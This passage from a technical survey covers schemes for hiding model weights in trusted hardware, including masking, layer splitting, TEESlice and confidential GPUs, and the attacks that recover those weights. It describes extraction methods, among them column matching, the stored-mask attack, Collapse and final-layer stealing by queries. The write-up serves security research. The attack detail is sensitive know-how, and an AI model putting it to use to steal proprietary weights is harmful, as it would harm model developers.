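Finally, it shuffles the columns. If v is (5, 3), for example, then doubling the column (1, 3) and adding three times v gives (17, 15). The second entry was three times the first in the original column but is slightly smaller than the first in the disguised one, so comparing directions no longer works.

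The TEE can undo the masking with little computation because every column's mask is a multiple of the same vector, v. It multiplies the activations by v once to get one number per token, then uses that number to correct all the columns. ArrowCloak reduced the ArrowMatch attack's success to nearly the black-box baseline.

### Removing the shared direction

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that the shared vector v also makes ArrowCloak easy to undo. The mask shifts each column by a different amount, but always along v, so the device owner can remove it by ignoring the part of every column that lies along v. In BERT, that leaves 767 of 768 dimensions in which to compare the columns with the public model's.

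The device owner doesn't know v, but it is easy to find. In ArrowCloak's released code, the proportions k are random whole numbers from 0 to 4. For a matrix with 768 columns, this makes v roughly 68 times as long as a typical column. That estimate assumes the columns don't largely cancel out, and Liu and colleagues found that they don't. A mask that strong hides each column well, but it also becomes the dominant pattern in the whole matrix. In three models, Liu and colleagues estimated v's direction to within 0.032 degrees, even in the worst layer. A much shorter v would be harder to find, but it would also turn the columns less and leave them more exposed to ArrowMatch.

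Across six combinations of model and task, the attack correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. It used only the public model and the disguised weights, without any queries or training data. The reconstructed classifiers behaved almost like the originals:

| Model and task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | How often the two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, sorting images into 100 classes | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
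| BERT, judging sentiment | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging sentiment | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A copy of a model that outlines polyps in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output. Copies of two image generators were less exact. Examples from one of them, an emoji generator, kept the main subject but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

Using more shared vectors is an obvious fix. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT and compared the extra arithmetic in the TEE with the arithmetic needed to run all 72 protected matrices there.

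| Number of shared vectors (rank) | Columns matched | Agreement with the original | TEE arithmetic, as a share of running every protected matrix inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. At rank 512 the mask finally protects the model, but the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would if the matrices had stayed inside it. Even at rank 256, with half the arithmetic in the TEE, the copy agreed with the original about three-quarters of the time. An attacker who fine-tuned these damaged copies on a little task data would probably do better, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

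### ArrowCloak's claimed link to Learning with Errors

ArrowCloak came with an argument that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes many pairs (a, b), where a is a random list and

b = a·s + e (mod q).

Here e is a small random error, and "mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q. Anyone could find s by solving linear equations if there were no errors, but cryptographers believe that the errors make finding s hard for suitable choices of the numbers.

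Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. To prove that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE is to solve, Wang, Dong and colleagues needed to show that any efficient method of breaking ArrowCloak could be used to solve LWE efficiently. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like an LWE equation. This doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, because an easy problem can have the same form as a hard one.

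The arithmetic doesn't work either. Weights are fractions, while LWE uses whole numbers, so the argument requires multiplying each matrix by the same large factor and rounding. Suppose the factor is 100 and the original equation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After conversion, the left side is 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the right side is 25. Taking remainders doesn't fix the mismatch. The remainders also matter because, under mild conditions, LWE without them is easy to solve with ordinary least-squares regression, according to earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues.

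LWE also requires a to be uniformly random and e to be independent of it. In ArrowCloak, the quantities used as a and e both depend on the private weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues had checked only whether the errors, here the differences between the public and private weights, followed a bell curve and had enough spread. In BERT, all 73 protected layers passed both checks, but Liu and colleagues still matched every column. In the two image generators, none of the 256 layers had errors that followed a bell curve.

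Chiang and colleagues, who released the rival system MOSAIC on July 31, 2026, had also found a flaw in the LWE argument. But a scheme can be secure even if its proof is wrong, and they didn't test whether anyone could recover the weights in practice. The attack by Liu and colleagues shows that someone with the public model can recover them.

### Masks drawn from a small store

The operations above disguise the weights. Many systems also add a random vector m to the activations, and the TEE then needs mW to correct the result.

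Saini and colleagues measured the delay this causes for LLaMA-3 8B with an Intel SGX enclave. When the TEE computed mW afresh each time, the first token took 187 seconds for a 128-token prompt. They then had the TEE store a few random vectors and their products with W. It made each new mask by mixing the stored vectors in random proportions, and found mW by mixing the stored products in the same proportions. The first token then took 3.61 seconds.

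Memory limits the number of stored vectors, K. For each layer, the TEE needs K vectors of 14,336 numbers and K products of 4,096 numbers, at four bytes per number. With 32 layers and 128 MB of protected memory (134,217,728 bytes), the limit is

32 × K × (14,336 + 4,096) × 4 ≤ 134,217,728,

so K can be at most 56. In practice it has to be lower, because the TEE needs memory for other things.

Every mask is therefore a mixture of at most 56 vectors, in a space with 14,336 dimensions. For example, if each mask had only three numbers, the TEE might store the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). In both, the first number minus the second plus the third equals zero, so the same is true of any mixture of them. If the activations are (5, 2, 4) and the mask is 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 10 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 13, 10), the accelerator receives their sum, (8, 15, 14). The same combination is 8 − 15 + 14 = 7 for the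 masked numbers and 5 − 2 + 4 = 7 for the original activations, so the mask doesn't hide it. With 56 stored vectors in LLaMA-3 8B, at least 14,280 independent combinations reach the accelerator unmasked.

The device owner doesn't know the stored vectors, but can work out which directions they cover after seeing slightly more than K masks. Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secret shuffles in a simulated system modelled on TransLinkGuard. One layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of the 405-billion-weight Llama took about 101 minutes. The recovered 8B model was an exact copy, with the same 82.34% score on school mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second without the TEE, compared with 18 for the protected version. Unlike the attacks on column directions, this attack doesn't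 need a public starting model.

The attack takes more than passive watching, because the attacker has to feed chosen activations to the TEE. This is possible in TransLinkGuard because the accelerator supplies them. Saini and colleagues added the stored masks to the design themselves, arguing that it would be too slow without them. A system that uses fresh masks doesn't have this flaw.

Checking the accelerator's work might expose an attacker who sends false activations, but a popular way of checking has the same weakness. SOTER and TSQP hide test inputs among the real ones, and they make the test inputs by mixing a small stored set, which has ten members in SOTER. Saini and colleagues simulated SOTER's check and could tell the tests from the real data, which would let an attacker answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

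Storing more vectors only slows the attack, in proportion to K. Mixing a random selection of them each time doesn't help either, because the masks still lie in the same small space.

Saini and colleagues underestimate how much time fresh masks add for the largest model. They estimate that computing mW for the 405-billion-weight Llama takes nearly a second per layer, which is consistent with their measurement on the smaller model, since the matrix is about 15 times as large. But their total of up to 32 seconds per token assumes 32 layers, the number in the 8-billion-weight model. The 405-billion-weight model has 126, so the total is closer to two minutes per token. The dimensions in their paper also imply more than 32 layers, because 32 layers of that width would hold only about 100 billion weights. The correction strengthens their argument that designers feel pressure to take the shortcut.

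### One attack on all four operations

If each operation is weak by itself, a designer might hope that a combination is strong. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that any affordable combination of the four, in any order, simplifies to

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ,

where S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Two shuffles in a row are just another shuffle, and two scalings are another scaling. Adding two low-rank masks gives a third, with a rank no higher than the sum of the two. Stacking up more operations therefore makes the masks larger or denser, but it doesn't produce a new kind of disguise.

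Because the combined form includes the individual masking schemes as special cases, a single attack, Collapse, can target them all. It exploits the common practice of changing secret keys every few rounds, which is meant to stop an attacker from accumulating observations of one mask. Each change gives the device owner another view of the same weights under a different mask, and comparing four or more views helps separate the weights from the masks. In tests on BERT, Collapse lined up all the columns, recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity, and found more than 99% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed. It relies on the public model to put the columns back in their original order.

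Collapse reached about 90% accuracy with the disguised weights. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same weights without first undoing the disguise, the resulting models averaged only about 40%, compared with 62.5% for the black-box attacker, who started from the public model. A designer who tried only direct fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that a thief would do better with the public model than with the exposed weights.

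Zhou and colleagues then added two operations meant to hide column directions. One replaces each column with a mixture of a few columns. The other also mixes the rows, which requires the TEE to transform the activations before sending them out. If M₁ and M₂ are the secret mixing matrices, the accelerator receives XM₁ and M₁⁻¹WM₂. When it multiplies them, M₁ and its inverse cancel:

(XM₁)(M₁⁻¹WM₂) = XWM₂.

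The TEE then undoes M₂. Both mixing matrices and their inverses are mostly zeros, which keeps the computation small. The complete scheme also includes the older sparse and low-rank masks.

Against this design, copies made with Collapse were on average 1.00 times as accurate as the black-box attacker's, with ratios ranging from 0.78 to 1.31. The highest ratio came from the smaller Qwen model on sentiment, where the Collapse copy scored 66.9% and the black-box copy 51.2%. The black-box score is close to guessing and comes from a single run, so a poor baseline may explain part of the gap. The low ratios make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker whose copy did worse than the black-box version could use the black-box version instead. Counting those cases as 1.00 raises the average to about 1.06.

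Zhou and colleagues tested the new scheme with the original Collapse attack, which looks for columns that survive individually, but the scheme is designed so that none do. They don't claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also looked strong when its designers tested it against the attack it was meant to stop. The new scheme leaves some structure too, because each mixture has to involve only a few rows and columns for the TEE to undo it with little computation. Nobody has shown whether this structure is enough to recover the weights.

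"Cheap" here means that the masking takes few operations, but it can still be slow. In a prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds to process 768 tokens with the new scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU accounted for only about 5 and 6 milliseconds of that, respectively, and the rest went to disguising data, moving it and correcting the results. At that rate, the new scheme would need almost 11 seconds for all 12 blocks of this 110-million-weight model. The TEE part was written in Python and communicated with the GPU through network-style connections, so better engineering could make it much faster.

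### Which proofs fit real models

The stored-mask flaw has a sound fix for activations. The masks stay confined to a small space unless the TEE stores at least as many vectors as the activations have dimensions (14,336 for the matrix above). Mixing all of those vectors for every mask would take as much work as the original multiplication. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) mixes only a few at a time, chosen in secret. Its proof relies on a variant of Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), a relative of LWE in which most of the errors are zero. Under that assumption, the sparse mixtures look random to the accelerator.

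Maverick also handles the arithmetic of a real model. It converts weights and activations to whole numbers, computes modulo a 31-bit number, and chooses the scale so that no result is large enough to wrap around. This changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.04% on two Qwen models and by 0.2% on the 400-billion-weight Llama 4.

However, Maverick hides the user's text, not the weights, which are public in the models it is designed for. It also needs a lot of memory, since the stored products for a matrix take up at least as much space as the matrix. A trusted GPU or a desktop computer can hold them, but a phone's TEE can't.

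Proofs for hidden weights are harder to apply. In *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026) calculated how much a low-rank mask can hide when all the arithmetic is modular. If the matrix entries are random bits, a mask of rank 10 keeps the server's chance of guessing any given entry below 50.05%, however much computing power the server has. They also proved that no additive mask of the same rank chosen independently of the data can do much better by this measure.

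But that result assumes that every possible matrix is equally likely, which is far from true of trained weights. Cohen and colleagues extend the guarantee to other matrices, but it weakens as the attacker knows more in advance. For a mask of rank 16 with 31-bit numbers, their formula gives no meaningful guarantee once the attacker knows 992 bits in advance. If the weights are 8-bit numbers, the attacker already knows 23 of the 31 bits in each entry, so 44 weights out of millions are enough to void the guarantee. A smaller range of numbers wouldn't solve this, because the range has to be large enough for sums of thousands of products. The public model gives the attacker far more knowledge. The proof therefore offers no protection for real weights, though this doesn't show that every low-rank mask is breakable.

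Cohen and colleagues also show that no mask whose rank is small compared with the matrix can provide a useful guarantee of differential privacy. Such a guarantee would require that changing one entry of the matrix barely affects what the server sees.

Refael and colleagues' proof for SLIP applies to exact modular arithmetic, but it covers only the messages exchanged while the model runs, not the weights already on the device.

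MOSAIC comes closest to a proof that covers the weights. Merbaum and colleagues, who built the competing Maverick, report that MOSAIC hides the model and the user's input, with security based on LWE and LPN. Cohen and colleagues describe its approach as low-rank factors with additional noise. The noise addresses the weakness of ArrowCloak and LoRO because it spreads beyond the few shared directions, so the device owner can't remove it by ignoring them. But removing noise that fills a whole matrix would take the TEE a lot of computation, for the same reason that removing R would. According to Merbaum and colleagues, MOSAIC leaves some noise in its outputs. It also doesn't check that the accelerators have computed correctly.

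It is unclear how much the noise affects long answers. A commenter on zkSecurity's news site quotes the claim that MOSAIC matches ordinary 16-bit inference on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and objects that one benchmark can't show how errors build up when a model writes at length. The comment is anonymous, but the concern is reasonable because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

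MOSAIC is also meant for different hardware from most schemes in this exchange. It uses a trusted GPU, such as a confidential one, to direct several ordinary GPUs over a fast connection. When Merbaum and colleagues compared schemes using a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on H200 GPUs, MOSAIC's trusted side took 43 milliseconds per token, with three untrusted GPUs doing the outsourced work. This could help a data centre get more out of a few confidential GPUs, but it doesn't help phones without a trusted GPU.

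Other cryptographic methods can hide the weights without trusted hardware, but they are much slower. *From Models to Services* reports that PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token. PUMA splits the work among three parties, and its security depends on all three following the protocol. In every such system the survey covers, the model's provider has to take part in the computation, so these systems can't protect a model that runs offline.

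None of these schemes gives a developer proven protection for weights on an ordinary phone or PC at a usable speed. The schemes whose proofs fit real arithmetic protect the activations rather than the weights, need a trusted GPU, or make the model far too slow. The only evidence that masks fast enough for such a device are secure is that some attacks on them failed, and later attacks have broken most of these masks.

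## What changes when no part of the model is public?

Most of the attacks described so far rely on the public model that the developer fine-tuned. A developer that trained a frontier model from scratch has published nothing for an attacker to download. That protects a split model only against those attacks, and the exposed part may be worth stealing on its own.

### What each attack needs

Some attacks need neither a public model nor access to the machine. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial models by sending queries over the internet. That layer turns the model's internal vector into a longer list of scores, one per possible token, and an attacker who collects enough of these scores can work out the layer's weights. OpenAI approved the test in advance and helped confirm the result. The attack recovers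 only the final layer, but some split designs hide only that layer.

The table sorts the attacks by what they require. A "view" is one disguised copy of the weights.

| Attack | Public starting model | Queries or task data | What the attacker observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate training, as in the tests by Li and colleagues | Yes | Under 1% of the training data | Exposed weights |
| ArrowMatch | Yes | Yes | One view |
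| The attack on ArrowCloak by Liu and colleagues | Yes | None | One view |
| Collapse, by Zhou and colleagues | Only in its last stage | Up to 1% of the task data | At least four views |
| The stored-mask attack by Saini and colleagues | No | None | Traffic between the TEE and the accelerator |
| Final-layer recovery by Carlini and colleagues | No | Many queries | Output scores only |

The stored-mask attack needs only the activations that the attacker feeds to the TEE, not outputs from the finished model. For LLaMA-3 8B with ten stored masks, the attacker needs 14,346 of these inputs per layer: ten to learn the masks and one for each of the 14,336 dimensions.

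Keeping the whole model private only partly blocks Collapse. Its first two stages, which line up the columns of several views and remove the low-rank mask, don't need a public model. LoRO uses only a low-rank mask and refreshes it, so those two stages should recover LoRO's weights exactly. This follows from the algebra, but Zhou and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models. Two other disguises also look weak even without a public model, because SOTER's scaling leaves one unknown number per exposed layer and a sparse mask leaves about 99% of the entries readable.

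Secret shuffles benefit most. An attacker with no reference copy can read every number in a shuffled matrix but can't look up where each column belongs. None of the attacks in the table undoes a shuffle in a from-scratch model if the TEE also uses a fresh mask every time. But fresh masks made an 8-billion-weight model take about three minutes to produce its first token.

The protection also lasts only as long as every related version stays secret. Developers often release several models trained from the same base. If one leaked, attackers could use it as the "public" starting model against the others.

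### Rebuilding the hidden layers

Layer partitioning leaves most of the weights in plain form, so the attacker has to replace only the missing ones. In the image study, hiding the first four layers protected almost nothing, because the attacker replaced them with the corresponding layers from a public model. Without a public model, the attacker has to start the missing layers from random numbers.

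*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five language models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights. The models were public, but the attacker didn't use the public copies of the hidden layers. The attacker knew the architecture and the exposed weights, replaced the hidden layers with random ones, and trained on about 51,000 exam questions and instructions. The training could use the complete model's answers or the hidden layers' output vectors.

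When the developer hid only the last layer of Llama2-70B, the attacker recovered most of the model's abilities:

| Ability | Original's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 74% | 73% |
| Reading | 65% | 60% |
| World knowledge | 53% | 40% |
| Code | 25% | 19% |
| Mathematics | 53% | 42% |
| General ability | 62% | 59% |

Hiding the bottom two layers, the ones nearest the input, worked much better than hiding the last layer. The copy was about as poor as one made with the whole model hidden. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the copy kept 72% of the original's score when the last layer was hidden and almost none when bottom layers were hidden. Huang, Li and colleagues used this finding to build SOLID, a system that estimates how many of a model's bottom layers need to be hidden.

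This is the best evidence that a from-scratch model could be split safely, and the overhead looks acceptable on a server. Llama2-70B has 80 layers, so two of them account for about 2.5% of the arithmetic and 3.4 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight. Even if those two layers ran in a TEE 50 times slower than the accelerator, the whole model would take a little over twice as long to run.

*SecureInfer* (2025), another split design, argues that choosing layers by depth is too coarse for language models because they spread meaning across layers, attention heads and token positions. The SOLID results suggest that depth does matter, at least against an attacker who retrains the missing layers on a modest amount of data.

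### Why failed retraining is weak evidence

SOLID includes a proof that any copy with a rebuilt bottom layer will fail, but the proof assumes an infinitely deep model with attention and no feed-forward blocks. In that model, even a tiny random error in the rebuilt layer ruins the output. Real models have a limited number of layers and still work despite small errors, such as those from rounding the weights, so the case for SOLID depends on the experiments.

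The attackers in those experiments probably had enough information to succeed. The bottom two layers of Llama2-70B contain about 1.7 billion weights, and they output 8,192 numbers for each token. About 210,000 tokens would yield as many numbers as there are unknown weights, and 51,000 examples would exceed that total even at five tokens each. If the attackers did have enough information, the attack failed because training didn't find the right weights, and a better method might find them.

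Something similar happened to TaylorMLP, a scheme that uses no secure hardware. It releases feed-forward weights in a transformed form that people can still run, though more slowly, and that is meant to be impossible to convert back. *Taylor Unswift* (2024), which introduced the scheme, replaced the protected weights of Llama-3-8B with random ones and tried to retrain them on the original's outputs. The copy's perplexity was about 257, compared with 12.7 for the original. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) then recovered the original weights from the released parameters without retraining.

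A determined thief could also spend far more on retraining. Suppose a developer spent $78 million training a frontier model, RAND's figure for GPT-4, and hid 2.5% of the weights. The computation needed to train on each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a thief who trained only the missing layers, using recorded inputs and outputs, would spend about 2.5% as much per token as the developer did. Even with as many tokens as the developer used, this would cost about $2 million.

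The TEE would limit this approach, because it has to process every token that the thief records. At 1,000 tokens a second, recording a trillion tokens on one machine would take 32 years. The thief could instead put new layers into the exposed model and train them on ordinary text, without using the TEE. Each token would then take about two-thirds as much compute as in the original training, because corrections must pass back through all the exposed layers to reach the bottom. The thief would save a lot of compute only if the exposed layers greatly reduced the number of tokens needed. Nobody appears to have measured that reduction for a large model.

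Research on pruning, which removes layers to make a model smaller, offers some clues:

- *No Free Swap* (2026) removed one of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, which raised perplexity from 23.5 to 24.2. Brief training on 25,600 tokens then repaired about 60% of the damage, after allowing for the improvement that the same training gave the complete model.
- *Ghosted Layers* (2026) repaired models with about a third of their layers missing. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images and text, the repair raised the average score from 47.9 to 55.4 with 11 of 32 language layers gone. The same method worked better than its rivals on Qwen3-14B with up to 15 of 40 layers missing.
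- *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed up to three-quarters of LLaMA-3-8B. With half the layers gone, the choice of which ones to remove still affected the results after retraining.

These results probably understate how hard a thief's job would be, because pruning removes the layers a model needs least, while a developer would hide the layers the model needs most. None of these experiments involves a model near the current frontier or a thief with a state's budget. A developer that relied on SOLID for frontier weights would leave 97.5% of the model exposed and depend on nobody finding a better way to rebuild the two hidden layers.

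### TEESlice: keep the private part separate from the start

TEESlice avoids that risk by never exposing a private weight. Li and colleagues split the model before training it on private data, reversing the usual order.

1. The developer takes a public model as the "backbone" and leaves its weights unchanged.
2. The developer attaches small private modules, called slices. Each takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds it into a nearby later layer. A slice is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds.
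3. The developer trains the slices on private data. Each slice has an importance score that scales its output, and the training penalises complexity as well as mistakes.
4. The developer removes the slices with very low scores and retrains the rest. As long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary private model's, the developer keeps removing the least important slices and retraining.
5. The TEE runs the remaining slices and the non-linear steps. The accelerator does the backbone's large multiplications.

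The accelerator holds only weights that anyone can download. Its inputs still depend on the private slices, so the TEE masks those inputs with fresh random numbers. The TEE also checks the accelerator's arithmetic with a secret vector *s*, computing W*s* in advance for each weight matrix W. When the accelerator returns *y* as the product of an input *h* and W, the TEE checks that *y* times *s* equals *h* times W*s*, which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication.

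Pruning made the private part small. Across 20 combinations of image network and dataset, the TEE did 3.44% of the arithmetic on average, ranging from 0.27% to 12.48%. The older methods needed the TEE to do at least 82% on average to stop model theft, though less to stop membership inference. Li and colleagues describe the overall saving as tenfold. On a desktop computer with a GPU, TEESlice was about 6 to 56 times as fast as running the whole model inside the TEE, depending on the network. ResNet18 went from about 8 images a second to between 47 and 65, compared with 289 on an unprotected GPU. VGG19, a larger network, went from 1.3 to between 45 and 71, compared with 84 unprotected.

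The protection was good but didn't quite match the black-box baseline in every test. Stolen copies were on average 1.32 times as accurate as the black-box attacker's, compared with at least 3.85 times for the older designs. In tests that varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, there was no statistically significant difference from the baseline.

### The language-model test

For large language models, Li and colleagues use low-rank adapters (LoRA) as the slices. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the output of a frozen layer. Training changes only the adapters, and the developer then prunes the ones with the smallest weights instead of training importance scores, which is hard in such large models.

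The paper presents an experiment on vision transformers as its large-language-model test. Vision transformers have a similar structure to language models but classify images. The researchers took four of them, added rank-4 adapters to two attention matrices in every block, and tested them on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. The adapters left after pruning accounted for 0.089% of the arithmetic on average, and accuracy fell by about 0.2%. The 0.089% figure covers only the adapters, not the non-linear steps or any attention work that the TEE has to do.

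Attention is a problem for this design because it multiplies two private quantities, the queries *q* and the keys *k*. With masks *r* and *t*, the accelerator computes

(*q* + *r*)(*k* + *t*) = *qk* + *qt* + *rk* + *rt*.

The TEE can prepare only *rt* in advance. Removing *qt* and *rk* takes at least as much work as computing *qk* directly. Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention blocks with a simpler kind that multiplies activations by fixed weights, though replacing all of them would make the model much less accurate. Someone must also train the new blocks' weights. If the developer trained them on private data and put them on the accelerator, doing so would break the rule that makes TEESlice safe.

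The only test on text used the small language model BART as a classifier:

| Task | Black-box attacker | Attacker facing TEESlice | Attacker with all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 50.9% | 50.9% | 92.6% |
| Spotting paraphrases (MRPC) | 68.9% | 68.6% | 85.1% |
| Judging whether one text implies another (RTE) | 48.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% |

TEESlice matched the baseline on all three tasks. Each task has only two possible answers, so the test doesn't show whether pruned adapters can give a model broad new abilities. Still, TEESlice protects weights in text and image models for the same reason: the only private data the accelerator could leak is masked activations.

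### How many bytes must stay secret

TEESlice works if everything private fits into a small addition to a public model, as it does for many fine-tuned models. A model trained from scratch has no public backbone, because all of its weights come from private training. The slice is then the whole model, so the TEE does all the arithmetic and TEESlice becomes whole-model shielding.

We can calculate the difference in size for LLaMA-3 8B by treating it first as a public backbone and then as if its developer had kept it private. Each of its 32 layers has a query matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 and a value matrix of 4,096 × 1,024. A rank-4 adapter needs 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 weights for the query matrix and 4 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 20,480 for the value matrix. Over 32 layers, this comes to 1.7 million weights, or 3.4 MB at two bytes each. The other figures below are calculated the same way.

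| What must stay secret | 8 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-4 adapters on two matrices per layer | 3.4 MB | 51 MB |
| Rank-16 adapters on all seven matrices per layer | 84 MB | 1.2 GB |
| The whole model, trained from scratch | 16 GB | 810 GB |

The smaller adapter for the 8-billion-weight model would fit even in a 16 MB TrustZone allotment, with some room left for the computation. If the same model were trained from scratch, its owner would have to hide about 4,700 times as much data. For a 405-billion-weight model, the ratio is about 16,000. Larger adapters lower these ratios, but the rank-16 set for the 8-billion-weight model is too big for even the largest TrustZone allotments, which are 64 MB.

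A developer might create a public part by using somebody else's open model as the backbone and training secret slices to imitate the frontier model. That would protect the slices, but the customer would get a fine-tuned open model that is probably weaker than the frontier model. The developer could also publish an older model of its own and keep only the changes secret. After months of further training, though, the changes would normally affect every weight and take up about as much space as the new model. Publishing the older model would also give attackers the reference copy they had lacked.

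## What does whole-model shielding cost, and where can it run?

Designers of split models usually assume that shielding everything would make a model about 50 times slower. That figure compares a program inside a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) with one on an ordinary GPU, so it includes both the slowdown from isolation and the slowdown from giving up the GPU. A confidential GPU avoids the second, and the slowdown from isolation ranges from about 1% to about 40% in published measurements.

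### Measurements in data centres

Three of the main studies come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran each test with and without protection on the same server with eight B200 GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) made similar comparisons on the newer B300 for another vendor, Phala Network, but ran most of their main benchmarks only once. NVIDIA tested its own B300.

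The other groups each used one H100, the older chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) is from ETH Zurich, with support and hardware from Intel. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) is from Anonym, a Mozilla company. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is from the University of Murcia and IBM Research.

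| Study | GPU | Model and conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | 229 billion weights, tuned software | 1.5–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8 billion weights, standard software | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 397 billion weights, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 26–35 billion weights, standard software | 13–28% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 7 billion weights | 4–8% |
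| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 7 and 30 billion weights | 15–17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models taking turns on one GPU | 31–41% |

The reported slowdowns vary partly because the papers calculate them differently. The last two papers in the table divide the drop in speed by the protected speed instead of the unprotected speed, which gives a larger percentage. In the Mozilla study, for example, throughput on the smaller model fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second. That is a loss of 15%, but the paper reports 17.7%, which is the extra capacity an operator would need to make up for the loss. The table lists both papers' results as losses from the unprotected speed.

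The Mozilla study also found that users waited 22–28% longer on average for the first token. Most of the wait was time in a queue, because the researchers sent the smaller model ten requests a second, and their other tests show that the server could finish only about 1.5 a second. When they limited the number of requests in progress, the typical request took 12–16% longer on the smaller model and about 9% longer on the larger one. These figures leave out one test in which only the protected server had reached its limit.

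### Where the time goes

Protection barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang had a B300 perform 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row, which took 7.03 seconds without protection and 7.04 with it. But copying data from the main processor to the GPU slowed from 55 GB per second to 11. They cite a 2024 benchmark of the H100 by Zhu and colleagues that had already identified these transfers as the source of the overhead.

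The weights stay on the GPU once loaded, but for every token the CPU still has to launch a series of kernels, which are small GPU programs that each do one job, such as a matrix multiplication. In confidential mode, each launch goes through an encrypted command channel.

Asad and Grunseid measured this with a test program that imitates a 36-layer language model. Each layer needs five multiplications, and one more produces the scores for the next token, so the processor launches 36 × 5 + 1 = 181 kernels per step. A launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. The expected delay per step is therefore

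181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

They then recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a stored sequence of kernels that the processor can launch with a single command.

| How the processor launches the work | Unprotected step | Protected step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| One graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The graph cut the delay by about 98%, from 3.7 milliseconds to 0.09. The 12-microsecond figure accounts for only 60% of the original delay, so the simple formula is incomplete. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum and measured about 31 microseconds when the protected virtual machine had eight GPUs.

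Real serving software often can't record a whole step. vLLM, a popular serving program, breaks the recording at every attention layer, which leaves an estimated total of about 185 launches. With a 9-billion-weight model and eight requests at a time, a step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. The extra 2.3 milliseconds is roughly fixed, so it matters less when a step serves more users and therefore takes longer.

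### Small copies and lost overlap

In Yin and Wang's test with 128 simultaneous requests, protection lengthened the average step from 21.5 milliseconds to 30.2. They traced nearly all of the delay to small copies from the processor to the GPU. One type of copy took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03, and the software made 1,138 of them during the test. They don't think launches are the main problem, because an extra 2.3 milliseconds from launches would explain only about a quarter of the delay. Recording more of the step in a graph didn't help.

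Both vendors found that confidential mode interferes with overlapping work, so they agree more than this suggests. Serving software normally copies the results of one step back to the processor while the GPU starts the next. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the scheduling program, and the GPU waits. On standard software, Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilisation drop from 74% to 57%, which accounts for the 34–39% losses in the table.

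They fixed this mainly by moving the wait to a separate processor thread. With the patch, a 72-billion-weight model on one B200 ran within 1% of its unprotected speed with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. NVIDIA describes a similar change to SGLang, another serving program. Customers who install software without the patch should expect the larger loss seen before the fix.

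Yin and Wang recovered part of the lost speed by changing one setting so that the software stops trying to overlap the work. Protected throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, still 9% below the 4,522 reached without protection. The operator loses that 9% by turning on protection, because nobody would choose the setting on an unprotected server. Yin and Wang don't attribute the loss to confidential computing, however, because the setting also slows down an unprotected server.

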